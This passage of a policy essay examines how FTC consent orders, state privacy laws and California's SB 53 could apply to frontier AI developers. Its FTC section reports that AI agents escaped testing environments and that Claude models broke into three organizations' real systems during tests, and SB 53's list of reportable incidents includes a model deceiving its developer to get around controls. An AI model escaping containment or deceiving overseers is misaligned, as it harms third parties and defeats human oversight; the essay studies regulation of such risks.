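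The more basic problem is that a common law judge hears two sides and a higher court can correct the result, whereas in a consent order the FTC writes the accusation and usually the remedy too. A company has little reason to fight when it can settle without paying money or admitting wrongdoing. David Vladeck, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that his staff would not bring a close case on data security. That is sensible for an agency with limited resources, but it means the cases that would have shown the limits of the law never arose. The Mercatus Center, a market-oriented research group, adds that Congress never gave the FTC specific responsibility for overseeing data and privacy, and that the agency has largely preferred settling cases to writing substantive rules.

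### Facebook, from order to penalty

Facebook is the main test of what a consent order can do to a very large company. In November 2011 the FTC accused it of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. In one episode, Facebook had changed its website so that details users had hidden, such as their lists of friends, became public. The order became final in August 2012 and required no payment. Facebook had to stop misrepresenting its privacy settings, get users' express consent before overriding them, and run a privacy program with outside assessments every two years until 2032.

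In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on Facebook users through a personality quiz app. Facebook put the number at up to 87 million people. Most of them had never used the app, but Facebook let apps collect data on users' friends. Facebook had known about the transfer since December 2015. An outside assessment required by the FTC's order, covering February 2015 to February 2017, nevertheless found Facebook's privacy controls effective.

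In July 2019 the FTC announced a $5 billion penalty against Facebook for violating the 2012 order, by far the largest it had ever obtained in a privacy case. Facebook also accepted a new twenty-year order that required it to create an independent privacy committee on its board and required Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, to certify compliance personally. The commissioners approved the settlement 3 to 2, and the dissenters objected that it did not change Facebook's business model or hold Zuckerberg liable. The judge who approved the settlement in 2020 wrote that the allegations called into question whether the existing laws were adequate.

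Facebook's penalty was substantial, at about a month of its 2018 revenue. Google's 2012 penalty for bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser was $22.5 million, or roughly five hours of its revenue. But the FTC could collect from Facebook only because the company had already signed an order. More than seven years passed between the first accusation and the first payment, and the data left Facebook during that time.

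### The agency's limits

The best-known weakness is that the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of Section 5. It can seek civil penalties if a company breaks an existing order, or a statute or rule that carries them, such as the children's privacy rule. Of more than 170 privacy settlements by 2014, Solove and Hartzog found only one, Google's, that brought a civil penalty purely for violating Section 5 in breach of an earlier order.

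Starting in the 1980s, the FTC persuaded courts that Section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it seek injunctions, also let it recover money for consumers. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that reading in April 2021 in AMG Capital Management v. FTC, a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay $1.27 billion. The FTC can still recover money for consumers by another route. Unless the company broke a specific rule, however, the FTC must first win an administrative case and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

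General rules would solve much of this, because a first violation of a rule can bring a penalty. Congress gave the FTC a formal procedure for writing them in 1975. After a stand-off over the agency's ambitions, Congress added more procedural hurdles in 1980, and the FTC abandoned the procedure, as Szoka (2014) recounts. The agency has used it occasionally since. In August 2022 it asked for comments on possible rules about commercial surveillance and data security, but it had not proposed any by the time its leadership changed in January 2025. The FTC must also show that a practice is prevalent before it can ban it by rule. That requirement would suit frontier AI poorly, because a dangerous release might come from just one of a handful of developers.

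The FTC's privacy division was also small, with about 45 people in 2014. By then the agency had brought an average of about ten privacy complaints a year since 1997. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the FTC lacks the resources to administer its consent orders properly, and points out that even perfect enforcement would begin only after a violation.

Finally, the FTC Act exempts banks, airlines and telephone companies when they act as carriers, and most nonprofits. These exemptions leave a serious gap in privacy regulation, but they matter much less for frontier AI because the leading American developers are ordinary companies.

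### A safety framework as a promise

Suppose a developer promises in a published safety framework that, before it releases any new frontier model, an outside laboratory will test whether the model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. The developer also promises not to release a model that fails. After a competitor announces a launch date, the developer releases its own model a week before the laboratory finishes testing.

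The GeoCities complaint suggests how the FTC could bring a case over an AI safety framework, by alleging that a company publicly described how it behaves and then behaved differently. The FTC would still have to show a material misrepresentation that was likely to mislead reasonable customers, as Free Press (2026), a media advocacy group, summarizes the standard. Each element is a little harder to prove for a safety framework than for a privacy policy.

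The FTC would first have to prove that the developer broke the commitment. It would need internal documents, which it can demand, such as the laboratory's contract, the test schedule and messages about the launch. The developer might reply that the framework described its intentions and allowed for exceptions, and the case would then depend on the exact wording.

The developer might instead have revised its safety framework the day before release. The FTC has challenged a similar change under privacy law. In 2004, it settled with Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading program, for changing its privacy policy and applying the new version to data it had collected under the old one. The FTC called this unfair because the old promise still covered that data. A safety framework has no equivalent of previously collected data because it mostly concerns models the company has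 not released yet, so a revision can govern a release the next day. The FTC could still argue that the company hid the change, but its deception case would be weak if the company had announced it.

Another question is who was misled. Few people read safety frameworks, which are technical, but few read privacy policies either, and the FTC still brings deception cases over those. Business customers probably read safety frameworks more carefully, and they can also count as consumers.

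Materiality is the most difficult element of a deception claim. The FTC normally presumes that an express claim matters to customers, but the developer could try to rebut this with evidence that people choose a chatbot for its price and abilities. A hospital or bank might well care about a supplier's safety testing, but someone who wants help with a cover letter might not. Deception law also exists to protect people who rely on a company's statements, and most of the people an engineered pathogen would kill would never have been the developer's customers or relied on anything it said. Privacy cases rarely have this problem, because the people a privacy policy is written for are usually the people whose data the company holds.

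The FTC could instead bring an unfairness claim, which doesn't require a broken promise. A pandemic would clearly cause substantial injury, and bystanders could not reasonably avoid it. It would be harder to show that releasing the model made a pandemic likely. Under the Third Circuit's approach, a small probability of an enormous harm might be enough, especially if the missing test would have cost little. The Eleventh Circuit's remark in the LabMD case suggests it would not be. The FTC would also have to weigh the benefits of a model that perhaps hundreds of millions of people find useful.

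If the FTC won a case against a developer, it would probably get an order requiring the developer to keep its commitments and submit to outside assessments for twenty years. The developer would pay nothing. A second breach could be expensive because the FTC can count violations broadly, as the Facebook penalty suggests.

The FTC's one tool that could work before a release is an injunction. After AMG, Section 13(b) still lets the agency ask a court to stop a company that is about to break the law, so it could, in principle, get a court to delay a model's release. This is much weaker than a power to block release. The FTC would have to learn of the missing test in time, and Section 5 does not require a developer to tell it anything before launch. It would then have to persuade a judge, within days, of a legal theory that no court has tested on a safety framework.

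### Why a careful lawyer would promise less

Suppose a second developer publishes a framework promising "appropriate safeguards" and "rigorous evaluation" but does no biological testing. It has behaved worse than the first developer, which at least hired a laboratory, but the FTC would find it much harder to identify a promise it broke.

Deception law punishes companies whose conduct doesn't match their statements. A company can comply by improving its conduct, which takes money and time, or by making its statements vaguer, which takes a lawyer a few hours. Solove and Hartzog describe this as the original flaw of FTC privacy enforcement, since most companies had no duty to promise anything.

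AI companies' privacy policies suggest that more than 25 years of FTC enforcement has not made such policies clear, even at companies with large legal departments. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and their policies often lacked essential information about how they did so. OpenAI's terms were spread over at least six documents. The study found that the FTC had made three other companies delete data and the algorithms trained on it, but had brought no privacy case against a developer of large language models.

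The FTC has treated a vague assurance of reasonable security as a promise to do what competent companies do, and then shown that the company fell short. This works for passwords and firewalls because engineers broadly agree on the minimum precautions. Developers and researchers have no similar agreement on the minimum testing needed to find out whether a model can help make a weapon, so the FTC would have to prove what "appropriate" means by calling experts who disagree. After LabMD, it would also need an order specific enough for a court to enforce.

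The voluntary accord that President Trump and AI executives signed on September 29, 2026 contains both vague and verifiable promises. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies will implement "robust internal controls", which could mean almost anything. They will also hire an independent external auditor to check the controls and will set up a board committee to review the results. Anyone can find out whether a company has hired an auditor. If a company publicly claimed to have hired one but had not, the FTC would have a fairly ordinary deception case.

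Developers have some reasons to avoid vague promises. Large customers may ask for details, and some developers compete on their reputation for safety. California also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework, so they can no longer promise nothing, though they may still be able to promise little.

### How the Rytr order disappeared

The FTC's handling of Rytr, a small company that sells an AI writing tool, shows that even a company that has signed a consent order may not stay bound by it.

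Rytr's tool could write customer reviews, among other things. In September 2024 the FTC accused the company of giving subscribers the means to deceive people and of offering an unfair service. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews, and the FTC thought the feature was probably useful only for producing fake ones. Rytr settled and agreed not to offer any service for generating reviews. The commissioners finalized the order in December 2024, with the two Republicans dissenting.

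One of the dissenters, Andrew Ferguson, became chairman in January 2025, and in March President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners. In July the White House used its AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review its past orders and, where appropriate, seek to change or cancel any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December 2025 the two remaining commissioners, both Republicans, voted to cancel the Rytr order, with the company's consent and without any court involvement.

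The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* (2025) gives serious legal reasons for its decision. The complaint did not allege that anyone had published a fake review written with the tool, or that Rytr knew customers were using it to break the law. The tool also had honest uses, such as drafting a review for the customer to edit. Ferguson had argued in his dissent that the same theory would condemn makers of pencils and printers. On unfairness, the FTC found that the complaint showed neither a likely injury nor any serious weighing of the tool's benefits.

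Even if all of this is right, the episode could still be worrying, because only the commissioners had changed in that year, not the facts or Section 5. In its order, the FTC relied on its broad discretion over what serves the public interest and said that reopening a case requires no higher standard than bringing one. If consent orders are a kind of common law, a new majority of commissioners can strike out a precedent by itself, with no opposing party.

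The Rytr reasoning also matters for frontier models, which have both lawful and unlawful uses. Baker Botts' *The AI Enforcement Seesaw*, a client note from another law firm, interprets the decision as shifting the threshold for AI cases from potential to actual harm. Under that reasoning, the FTC would struggle to act against a developer merely because someone might use its model to build a weapon. It would probably have to wait for evidence of actual misuse, or at least of the developer's knowledge. That may be a fair rule for fake reviews, which the FTC can deal with afterwards, but for a pandemic it means waiting for the event the law is supposed to prevent.

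The decision does not change the broken-promise theory. The FTC said it would continue to act against companies that deceive customers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer" and paid $193,000 to settle in early 2025. The same theory covers a developer that lies about its safety testing.

### The FTC's position in 2026

For a while in 2026, the FTC was most interested in political forms of AI deception. On July 1 it proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy. The argument, as the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit (2026) explains it, is that AI companies have for years marketed their products as giving the best answer they can, so a company that secretly steers its model away from a correct answer may be deceiving its users. The FTC (2026) approved the proposal 2–0 and cited Colorado's AI law as an example of a state pushing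 companies into such steering. The proposal came out of a December 2025 executive order that told the FTC to address state laws like it.

The proposal is about ideology, but its method of treating general marketing as an implied promise about how a model behaves could apply more widely. If advertising a model as helpful and reliable implies that it is accurate, advertising it as safe presumably implies that someone has tested it. Vague wording would then protect a company less, because the FTC could hold the company to the impression it created as well as to its exact text.

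There are two reasons for caution. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) allows that a company may avoid deception by truthfully disclosing the aims of its model, so a careful disclaimer might undo the implied promise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF 2026), a digital rights group, also told the FTC that the statement goes beyond Section 5 and violates the First Amendment by making a federal agency the judge of which AI answers are accurate enough. A case about missing safety tests would not raise the First Amendment objection in the same form, since the FTC would be checking the company's conduct rather than its model's answers.

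Meanwhile, the agency had opened a safety investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies during the summer, which it confirmed on September 30, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported that AI agents escaped from testing environments and carried out cyberattacks. Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026) reports that the investigation also covers METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities.

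On October 14 the FTC sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, got the details from one unnamed person. Each demand ran to more than 50 pages and asked for documents about security incidents and safeguards, along with marketing materials and privacy policies. The FTC also planned to make senior executives testify. One would expect this combination from an agency preparing a deception case, because it would let lawyers compare what a company told the public with what happened inside it. *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's essay, makes the same point about the technical reports that developers publish with their models. An investigative demand is not an accusation, though, and the FTC may find nothing it can use.

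One of the Anthropic incidents shows how much a deception case depends on finding the right statement. According to Brinsa, Anthropic told its model during tests that it was in a simulation with no internet access. A configuration mistake had left the test machines online, and three Claude models got into the real systems of three organizations. The earliest incidents were in April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July. Because Anthropic made the false statement to a model rather than a consumer, the FTC would need something the company had told its customers or the public, such as a claim that its tests were securely contained. An unfairness case would not require a statement, and the FTC could point to the three organizations, which could hardly have avoided the intrusions. It would still have to show that their injury was substantial, and at least two of them had not noticed the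 intrusions.

The White House will partly determine whether the FTC brings such a case. Ferguson co-chairs the president's Super Intelligence Force, a group set up to deal with AI companies, and has agreed with other officials that companies should not release unsafe systems. Nine months before the investigation became public, he voted to cancel the Rytr order because it burdened AI innovation.

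## State privacy laws and how they spread

The FTC can usually act only when a company has broken a promise, but a state privacy law also binds companies that have promised nothing. California passed the first comprehensive one in 2018. By December 2026, 23 states had such laws, and most of the laws outside California were based on a bill that Washington State had repeatedly failed to pass.

### Two ballot initiatives in California

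Californians can put a proposed law to a public vote by collecting enough signatures. Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, spent about $3 million on a privacy initiative and had more than 600,000 signatures by May 2018, far more than he needed. His initiative would have let people find out what companies knew about them, stop the sale of that information, and sue over any violation. Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to the campaign against it. Facebook had given the same amount but withdrew its support in April, a few weeks after the Cambridge Analytica story broke.

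California's legislature cannot amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it, and Mactaggart's text would have required a 70 percent vote for amendments. That gave companies a strong reason to prefer an ordinary statute, even one they disliked. Mactaggart offered to withdraw the initiative if the legislature passed something acceptable by June 28, the last day he could do so. Lawmakers put the new text into an existing bill on June 21. Both houses passed it on June 28 with no votes against, and Governor Jerry Brown signed it the same day. In return, the bill limited the initiative's right to sue to certain data breaches.

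The California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA) was written in a week and had gaps. Francis (2025) notes in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law*, a study for the Future of Privacy Forum, that the law gave consumers no right to correct inaccurate data and no special protection for sensitive information, both standard in other countries' laws. Business groups spent much of 2019 trying to narrow it further.

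Mactaggart responded with a second initiative, the California Privacy Rights Act, which 56 percent of voters approved in November 2020. It filled those gaps and created the California Privacy Protection Agency, now called CalPrivacy, with a guaranteed budget of at least $10 million a year. The Senate committee had removed this kind of dedicated regulator from Sam Ervin's bill in 1974. The initiative also restricted the legislature to amendments that further the law's purpose, which is one reason California resists federal preemption so strongly.

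In 1974, companies could ask Congress to study the private sector first, and the delay did not hurt them. In 2018, they faced a stricter law on a fixed date if they did not make a deal. Congress has never been under that kind of pressure because there are no national ballot initiatives. About half the states do not have them either.

### How Virginia's law became the template

California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law, but no other state has used it as the main model. The text that spread to other states came from the Washington Privacy Act. Legislators in Washington State, the home of Microsoft and Amazon, introduced that bill in 2019 and again in later years, but it never passed, largely because they could not agree on whether individuals should be able to sue.

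In March 2021, Virginia enacted a version of the Washington framework that did not allow private lawsuits. By the end of 2025, according to Francis, 18 of the 19 comprehensive state laws followed that framework. Those 18 laws covered about 108 million people, compared with 39 million in California. Colorado and Connecticut used the same structure but made it stricter, partly by borrowing from California, so lawyers also talk about a Colorado or Connecticut model.

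Industry had a lot to do with states choosing Washington's framework over California's. Reuters reported in 2021 that Amazon had drafted the Virginia bill and increased its political donations in the state tenfold over the previous four years. Francis cites Politico's reporting on coordinated lobbying for the Washington framework as a possible reason why the Californian model never caught on. Another reason he gives is that California's law kept changing through initiatives, amendments and regulations, so other states had no stable text to copy. Washington's bill was simpler and had been through several years of revision. Legislators with short sessions and few staff might have chosen it without any lobbying, although company recommendations helped.

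The dispute over private lawsuits is the best evidence of what companies cared about. In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a privacy bill that allowed some private lawsuits. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, and the legislature failed to override him (law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, *Vermont Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law*). In June 2026 he signed a version that didn't allow them. The advocacy group EPIC and Consumer Reports had urged legislators to vote against that version because it largely followed a model that they think fails to protect people (EPIC, *Vermont Governor Signs Data Privacy Bill*, 2026).

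Massachusetts may yet break the pattern. Its House voted 146 to 0 in June 2026 for a bill that would let individuals sue in some cases, according to WBUR's *Mass. House unanimously passes data privacy bill* (2026). The House and Senate had passed different versions, and neither had become law by October, when Suresh argued in *To maximize consumer protection* (2026) for keeping the right to sue.

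This history suggests that other states will not necessarily copy California's frontier AI law, SB 53, even though it came first. They may prefer a milder version that developers recommend.

### How many states have one

Twenty-three states have consumer privacy laws by the definition in Botero's *US State Privacy Legislation Tracker*, the usual reference, which the IAPP maintains. The tracker leaves out laws limited to one industry or one kind of data. Nineteen states acted between 2018 and 2024, none did in 2025, and Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont did in 2026. LaCasse's *Vermont becomes 23rd state to enact consumer privacy law* reports that Governor Scott signed Vermont's law on June 16. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) still counted 23 on November 13.

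Other counts are mostly older or include Florida. The law blog Byte Back (2026) counts 20 states at the start of the year and 24 by June, including Florida both times. Counts of 21 and 22 were briefly correct in between. Florida's law applies mainly to companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that also sell a lot of online advertising, run a large app store or make smart speakers. IAPP's *Defining ‘comprehensive’* excludes the law because it covers so few companies. Three of the seven other trackers the IAPP checked included Florida.

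Some of the state privacy laws that have passed are not yet in force. *The Vermont Data Privacy and Online Surveillance Act*, a note from the law firm Downs Rachlin Martin, counts 19 in effect. The four newest laws take effect in 2027, except Vermont's, which takes effect in 2028.

These "comprehensive" laws are not fully comprehensive, since most exempt small companies and many exempt nonprofits. They also leave out information that federal statutes such as HIPAA already cover, so they were built around the sectoral system.

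### What California and Virginia require

The two types give people fairly similar rights. They differ more in who enforces those rights and in how much a company can do before anyone exercises them.

| | California | Virginia |
|---|---|---|
| Basic rights | See, correct, delete and transfer data; stop its sale or its sharing for advertising | See, correct, delete and transfer data; refuse its sale, targeted advertising and profiling for major decisions |
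| Sensitive data | Company may use it until the person sets limits | Company needs consent first |
| Data minimization | Collection must be necessary and proportionate to a purpose people would reasonably expect, a compatible purpose, or one they agreed to | Collection must be necessary for whatever purposes the company discloses |
| Cure period | No right to one | 30 days, with no expiry date |
| Enforcers | Attorney general and CalPrivacy | Attorney general |
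| Private lawsuits | Only for certain data breaches | None |
| Employees and business contacts | Included | Excluded |

Data minimization means that a company collects no more data than it needs. Under Virginia's rule, the company largely decides what it needs by writing its privacy notice, so a broad notice permits broad collection. Francis calls this rule procedural because it depends on disclosure and consent, not on whether the purpose is good. California's regulations also consider what people would expect from their relationship with the company, which makes a surprising purpose harder to justify with fine print.

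A cure period gives a company time to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue. In Francis's survey, eight states guaranteed one permanently. Others let it lapse after a few years, and five, including California, left it to the enforcer's discretion or had none. Virginia's is permanent, so a company there can wait for a warning letter before complying. This may be reasonable for a missing opt-out link, but a company cannot undo a sale of data.

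The woman whose fitness app sold her heart trace would get different protection in different states. In Virginia the app needs her consent to use data that reveals a health diagnosis, but its lawyers could argue that a trace of an irregular rhythm is not a diagnosis. Virginia's law may not apply if the app has fewer than 100,000 users in the state and does not make most of its money from selling data. California defines sensitive data more broadly, but the app can sell the trace until she tells it to stop. Maryland's stricter law, passed in 2024, forbids the sale of sensitive data and allows an app to collect it only when strictly necessary for something she asked for.

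### Who enforces the laws, and for how much

California has had enforceable rules the longest. Its attorney general reached the first public settlement under the CCPA in August 2022, when the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million. Sephora had not told customers that it was selling their data and had ignored opt-out signals from their browsers. In July 2025 the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million, partly for sending advertisers article titles that suggested a reader had a particular illness.

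In March 2025, CalPrivacy issued its first major fine, $632,500 against the carmaker Honda, for making it too difficult for people to exercise their rights. In September it fined the farm-store chain Tractor Supply $1.35 million, the agency's largest fine up to then but less than the company's hourly revenue.

Texas has collected about a thousand times as much from individual companies. Meta agreed to pay the state $1.4 billion in July 2024 over Facebook's use of facial recognition to suggest names for people in photographs. Google agreed to pay $1.375 billion in May 2025 to settle claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. In 2022, forty other states settled with Google over location tracking for a combined $391.5 million.

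Neither Texas case used the state's comprehensive privacy law, which took effect in July 2024. The case against Meta relied on the state's general consumer protection law and a 2009 biometric data statute with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The Google suits used similar older laws. No state sued under a comprehensive privacy law until January 2025, when Texas sued the insurer Allstate and its subsidiary Arity over drivers' location data. Most of these newer laws cap penalties at $7,500 per violation, though the total could still be very large if a violation affected millions of people.

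The Texas results therefore show what one determined attorney general can do with a narrow law and high penalties, but they are weaker evidence of whether comprehensive laws work. State enforcers are at least pooling their efforts. Law360's *State Privacy Enforcer Consortium Adds Vermont To Ranks* reports that twelve now belong to a bipartisan group that began in 2025.

Some evidence also suggests that many companies do not follow the rules. In *Beyond GDPR*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check 4,116 privacy policies of augmented-reality apps, which overlay images on a phone's camera view, against 22 disclosure requirements drawn from state laws. Almost 45 percent of the policies missed more than eight requirements. Some of the developers are probably too small for the laws to apply to them, so a missing disclosure is not always a violation. These apps can collect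 data on faces, rooms and locations, and the omissions were especially common for biometric data and other sensitive uses.

### Illinois and the right to sue

Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can sue for $1,000, or $5,000 if the violation was reckless or intentional.

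Six Flags, an amusement park company, took a 14-year-old boy's thumbprint for a season pass without written consent. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that he did not have to show any further injury. The US Supreme Court had reached the opposite conclusion about the Privacy Act in Doe v. Chao.

The ruling made class actions extremely valuable. Facebook agreed to pay $650 million to Illinois users over the same photo-tagging feature that later led to the Texas settlement. Chen and colleagues also mention suits over Snapchat and TikTok filters and virtual try-on tools from Louis Vuitton and the makeup brand Charlotte Tilbury.

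In 2023 the Illinois court went further and held that every scan was a separate violation, in a suit by a White Castle employee who had to scan her fingerprint to see her pay records. The restaurant chain estimated that damages for its workers could exceed $17 billion. The judges acknowledged the problem and suggested that the legislature address it. In August 2024 the legislature limited each person to one recovery from a company for repeated collection by the same method, and confirmed that an electronic signature counts as written consent.

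People still have the right to sue, so the amendment was more of a correction than a retreat. But the episode gave companies their best argument against private lawsuits elsewhere, since a formula of $1,000 per scan had produced a figure unrelated to any harm. The argument for private lawsuits is that they can come sooner. Illinois residents sued Facebook over photo tagging in 2015, and private lawyers had a financial reason to start early. Texas had a similar law that only its attorney general could enforce, and he did not sue under it until 2022.

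### Do state laws converge and get stronger?

One optimistic view is that the states are gradually producing a national standard without Congress. Byte Back finds that most states are settling on a common framework, which makes compliance more predictable. Solove (2026), in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, also sees more similarities than differences among the laws. Most of them are similar to Virginia's.

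The laws have also become stricter since 2021. Nine states amended theirs in 2025, and Connecticut, Delaware, Maryland and New Hampshire did so in 2026. Connecticut replaced a requirement for teenagers' consent with a ban on selling their data or using it for targeted advertising. Utah added a right to correct data. Several states stopped exempting every company that is subject to a federal financial privacy law, partly because car dealers with a lending arm had been claiming the exemption covered their whole business.

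Delaware went furthest in 2026. From January 2027, its law will apply to companies with data on 10,000 residents, down from 35,000, according to the law firm Wiley's *State Privacy Patchwork Expands Again*. Sellers of sensitive data will have to show that the sale is "strictly necessary" for something the customer requested. The advertising industry opposed this restriction and lost, according to MediaPost's *Delaware Governor Signs Law Restricting Sale Of Sensitive Data* (2026), so lobbying does not always stop a state from strengthening an existing law.

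But as states strengthen their laws, the laws tend to become less alike, because the states do not strengthen the same things. Delaware will also require companies to investigate the third parties that receive their data, which no other state does. Vermont's law requires companies to disclose whether they use personal data to train large language models. Francis thinks the shared framework is becoming more fragmented as states add new rights and duties every year.

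The laws also don't always get stronger. California's legislature passed a bill to ban the sale of sensitive data, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Consumer Reports, *California governor vetoes bill banning the sale of sensitive consumer data*), calling the proposed ban "a step too far" (Law360, *Calif. Governor Vetoes Broad Ban On Sensitive Data Sales*). States have also been much less willing to change who can enforce the laws than to add duties for companies. Among the 19 laws in Francis's study, only California's has its own agency or lets individuals sue, and the suits are limited to data breaches.

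### What the patchwork costs

Critics of differing state laws usually complain that companies must pay to comply with all of them. CCIA, whose members include large technology companies, says inconsistent definitions, exemptions and consent rules raise costs and create uncertainty, and it wants a national framework instead.

The most widely quoted figure for the cost of state privacy laws comes from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies. In January 2022 it estimated that these laws could cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years, with at least $200 billion of that falling on small businesses.

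The estimate assumes that all fifty states pass laws. Besides compliance work such as audits and answering people's requests, it counts economic losses from having less data to use and from less effective advertising. Those losses may be real, but they come mostly from privacy protection itself. A single federal law that let people refuse targeted advertising would cause them too, so they cannot all be attributed to having many laws instead of one.

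California's own assessment has a different weakness, which is that it estimates only the cost of complying with the first law. Economists working for the attorney general estimated in 2019 that businesses would initially spend up to $55 billion to comply with the CCPA, about 1.8 percent of the state's annual output. They assumed a cost per company, ranging from $50,000 for those with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for those with more than 500, and multiplied it by the number of companies the law might cover. To comply with that first law, companies had to find out what data they held and build systems for handling requests. Those that have done so can reuse most of the work in Virginia or Vermont.

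The remaining cost is due to the patchwork. Companies must track amendments, adjust notices and contracts, and decide whether to apply the strictest rule everywhere or a different rule in each state. This is probably a real burden for a medium-sized company that operates nationwide, and a much smaller one for Google or Amazon. Neither estimate isolates this cost, and the trillion-dollar figure is almost certainly far too high as a measure of it.

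## State laws on frontier AI safety

California led on frontier AI safety as it had on privacy, but its first attempt failed. In August 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have made developers legally responsible for keeping their largest models from causing disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a much milder bill by the same senator. New York and Illinois have since passed laws that copy most of SB 53, often word for word.

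### SB 1047 and the veto

SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down completely. Before releasing it, the developer would have had to test whether it could cause a "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from, for example, a cyberattack on the power grid. The bill would have prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such a harm remained.

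Developers would have judged their own risks, with no agency approving models in advance, and an outside auditor would have checked their compliance every year. The attorney general could have asked a court to stop a dangerous practice, or sued after a disaster. The fine for a violation that hurt people or put the public in imminent danger could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30 percent for a repeat violation.

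OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Many objections concerned open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Developers can't control what others do with downloaded copies, so opponents expected companies to stop publishing such models rather than risk a lawsuit. That worry was fair, but the bill was meant to keep a model off the internet if it could help someone kill thousands of people.

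Newsom gave a different reason. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he said the bill applied stringent standards based on a model's size without properly considering whether anyone used it in a high-risk setting. On that view, a small model that controls hospital equipment may deserve more attention than a huge one that summarizes emails. This argument for regulating uses of AI suits biased hiring software better than engineered pathogens, where the danger lies in what the model can do for anyone who asks. Newsom does not seem to have held to it, since SB 53 has the same computation threshold and applies regardless of where people use a model. SB 53 differs from the earlier bill mainly in how much it requires of developers.

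After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of outside experts, which reported in June 2025. SB 53 was meant to carry out the group's recommendations. A California State Assembly analysis called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and described its approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to ensure safety. *New Laws for AI Developers*, a comparison of the two bills by the law firm Ifrah Law, points out that SB 53 has no shutdown requirement and greatly reduces developers' potential liability.

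Even the narrower bill lost provisions in the legislature. A second California State Assembly analysis describes a version that required annual outside audits, delayed until 2030 so that an auditing industry could develop. The enacted law does not require audits. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that lawmakers had weakened the bill after lobbying by technology companies.

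### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies its heavier duties only to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government and doesn't count a fall in share prices as property damage.

The central duty is to write and publish a safety framework and then comply with it. The text in the AGORA archive lists ten subjects that a framework must address, including how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, reduces the risk, uses outside evaluators, and protects unreleased models from theft. The framework must also address the dangers of models used only inside the company, including a model that gets around its overseers. The law sets no safety standard of its own, so each developer chooses its own thresholds and how to respond when a model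 crosses one.

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, and explain the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It can publish this on the day of release, so nobody outside the company has to see the assessments beforehand. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

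The developer in the earlier example promises that an outside laboratory will test each model for help with biological weapons, then releases one before the laboratory has finished. The FTC would have to show that this misled customers on a point that mattered to them. California's attorney general would only have to show that the company broke its own framework, which avoids the hardest part of the FTC's case. California law also requires the company to publish a framework, so it can't avoid liability by publishing nothing.

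The developer can still avoid a violation by revising its framework before the release, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. Customers might therefore learn about the missing test after they had started using the model. A vague framework would also be hard to challenge, because the law requires only a description of how the company "approaches" each subject.

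Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services:

- theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

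The deadline is 15 days after discovery. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Most of these definitions require someone to get hurt, so they probably did not cover the 2026 incidents in which Claude models broke into three organizations' systems during tests.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers. A developer may not punish employees who work on critical safety risks for reporting a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law, or use contracts to silence them. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule is strong but covers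 a small group, and other staff have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

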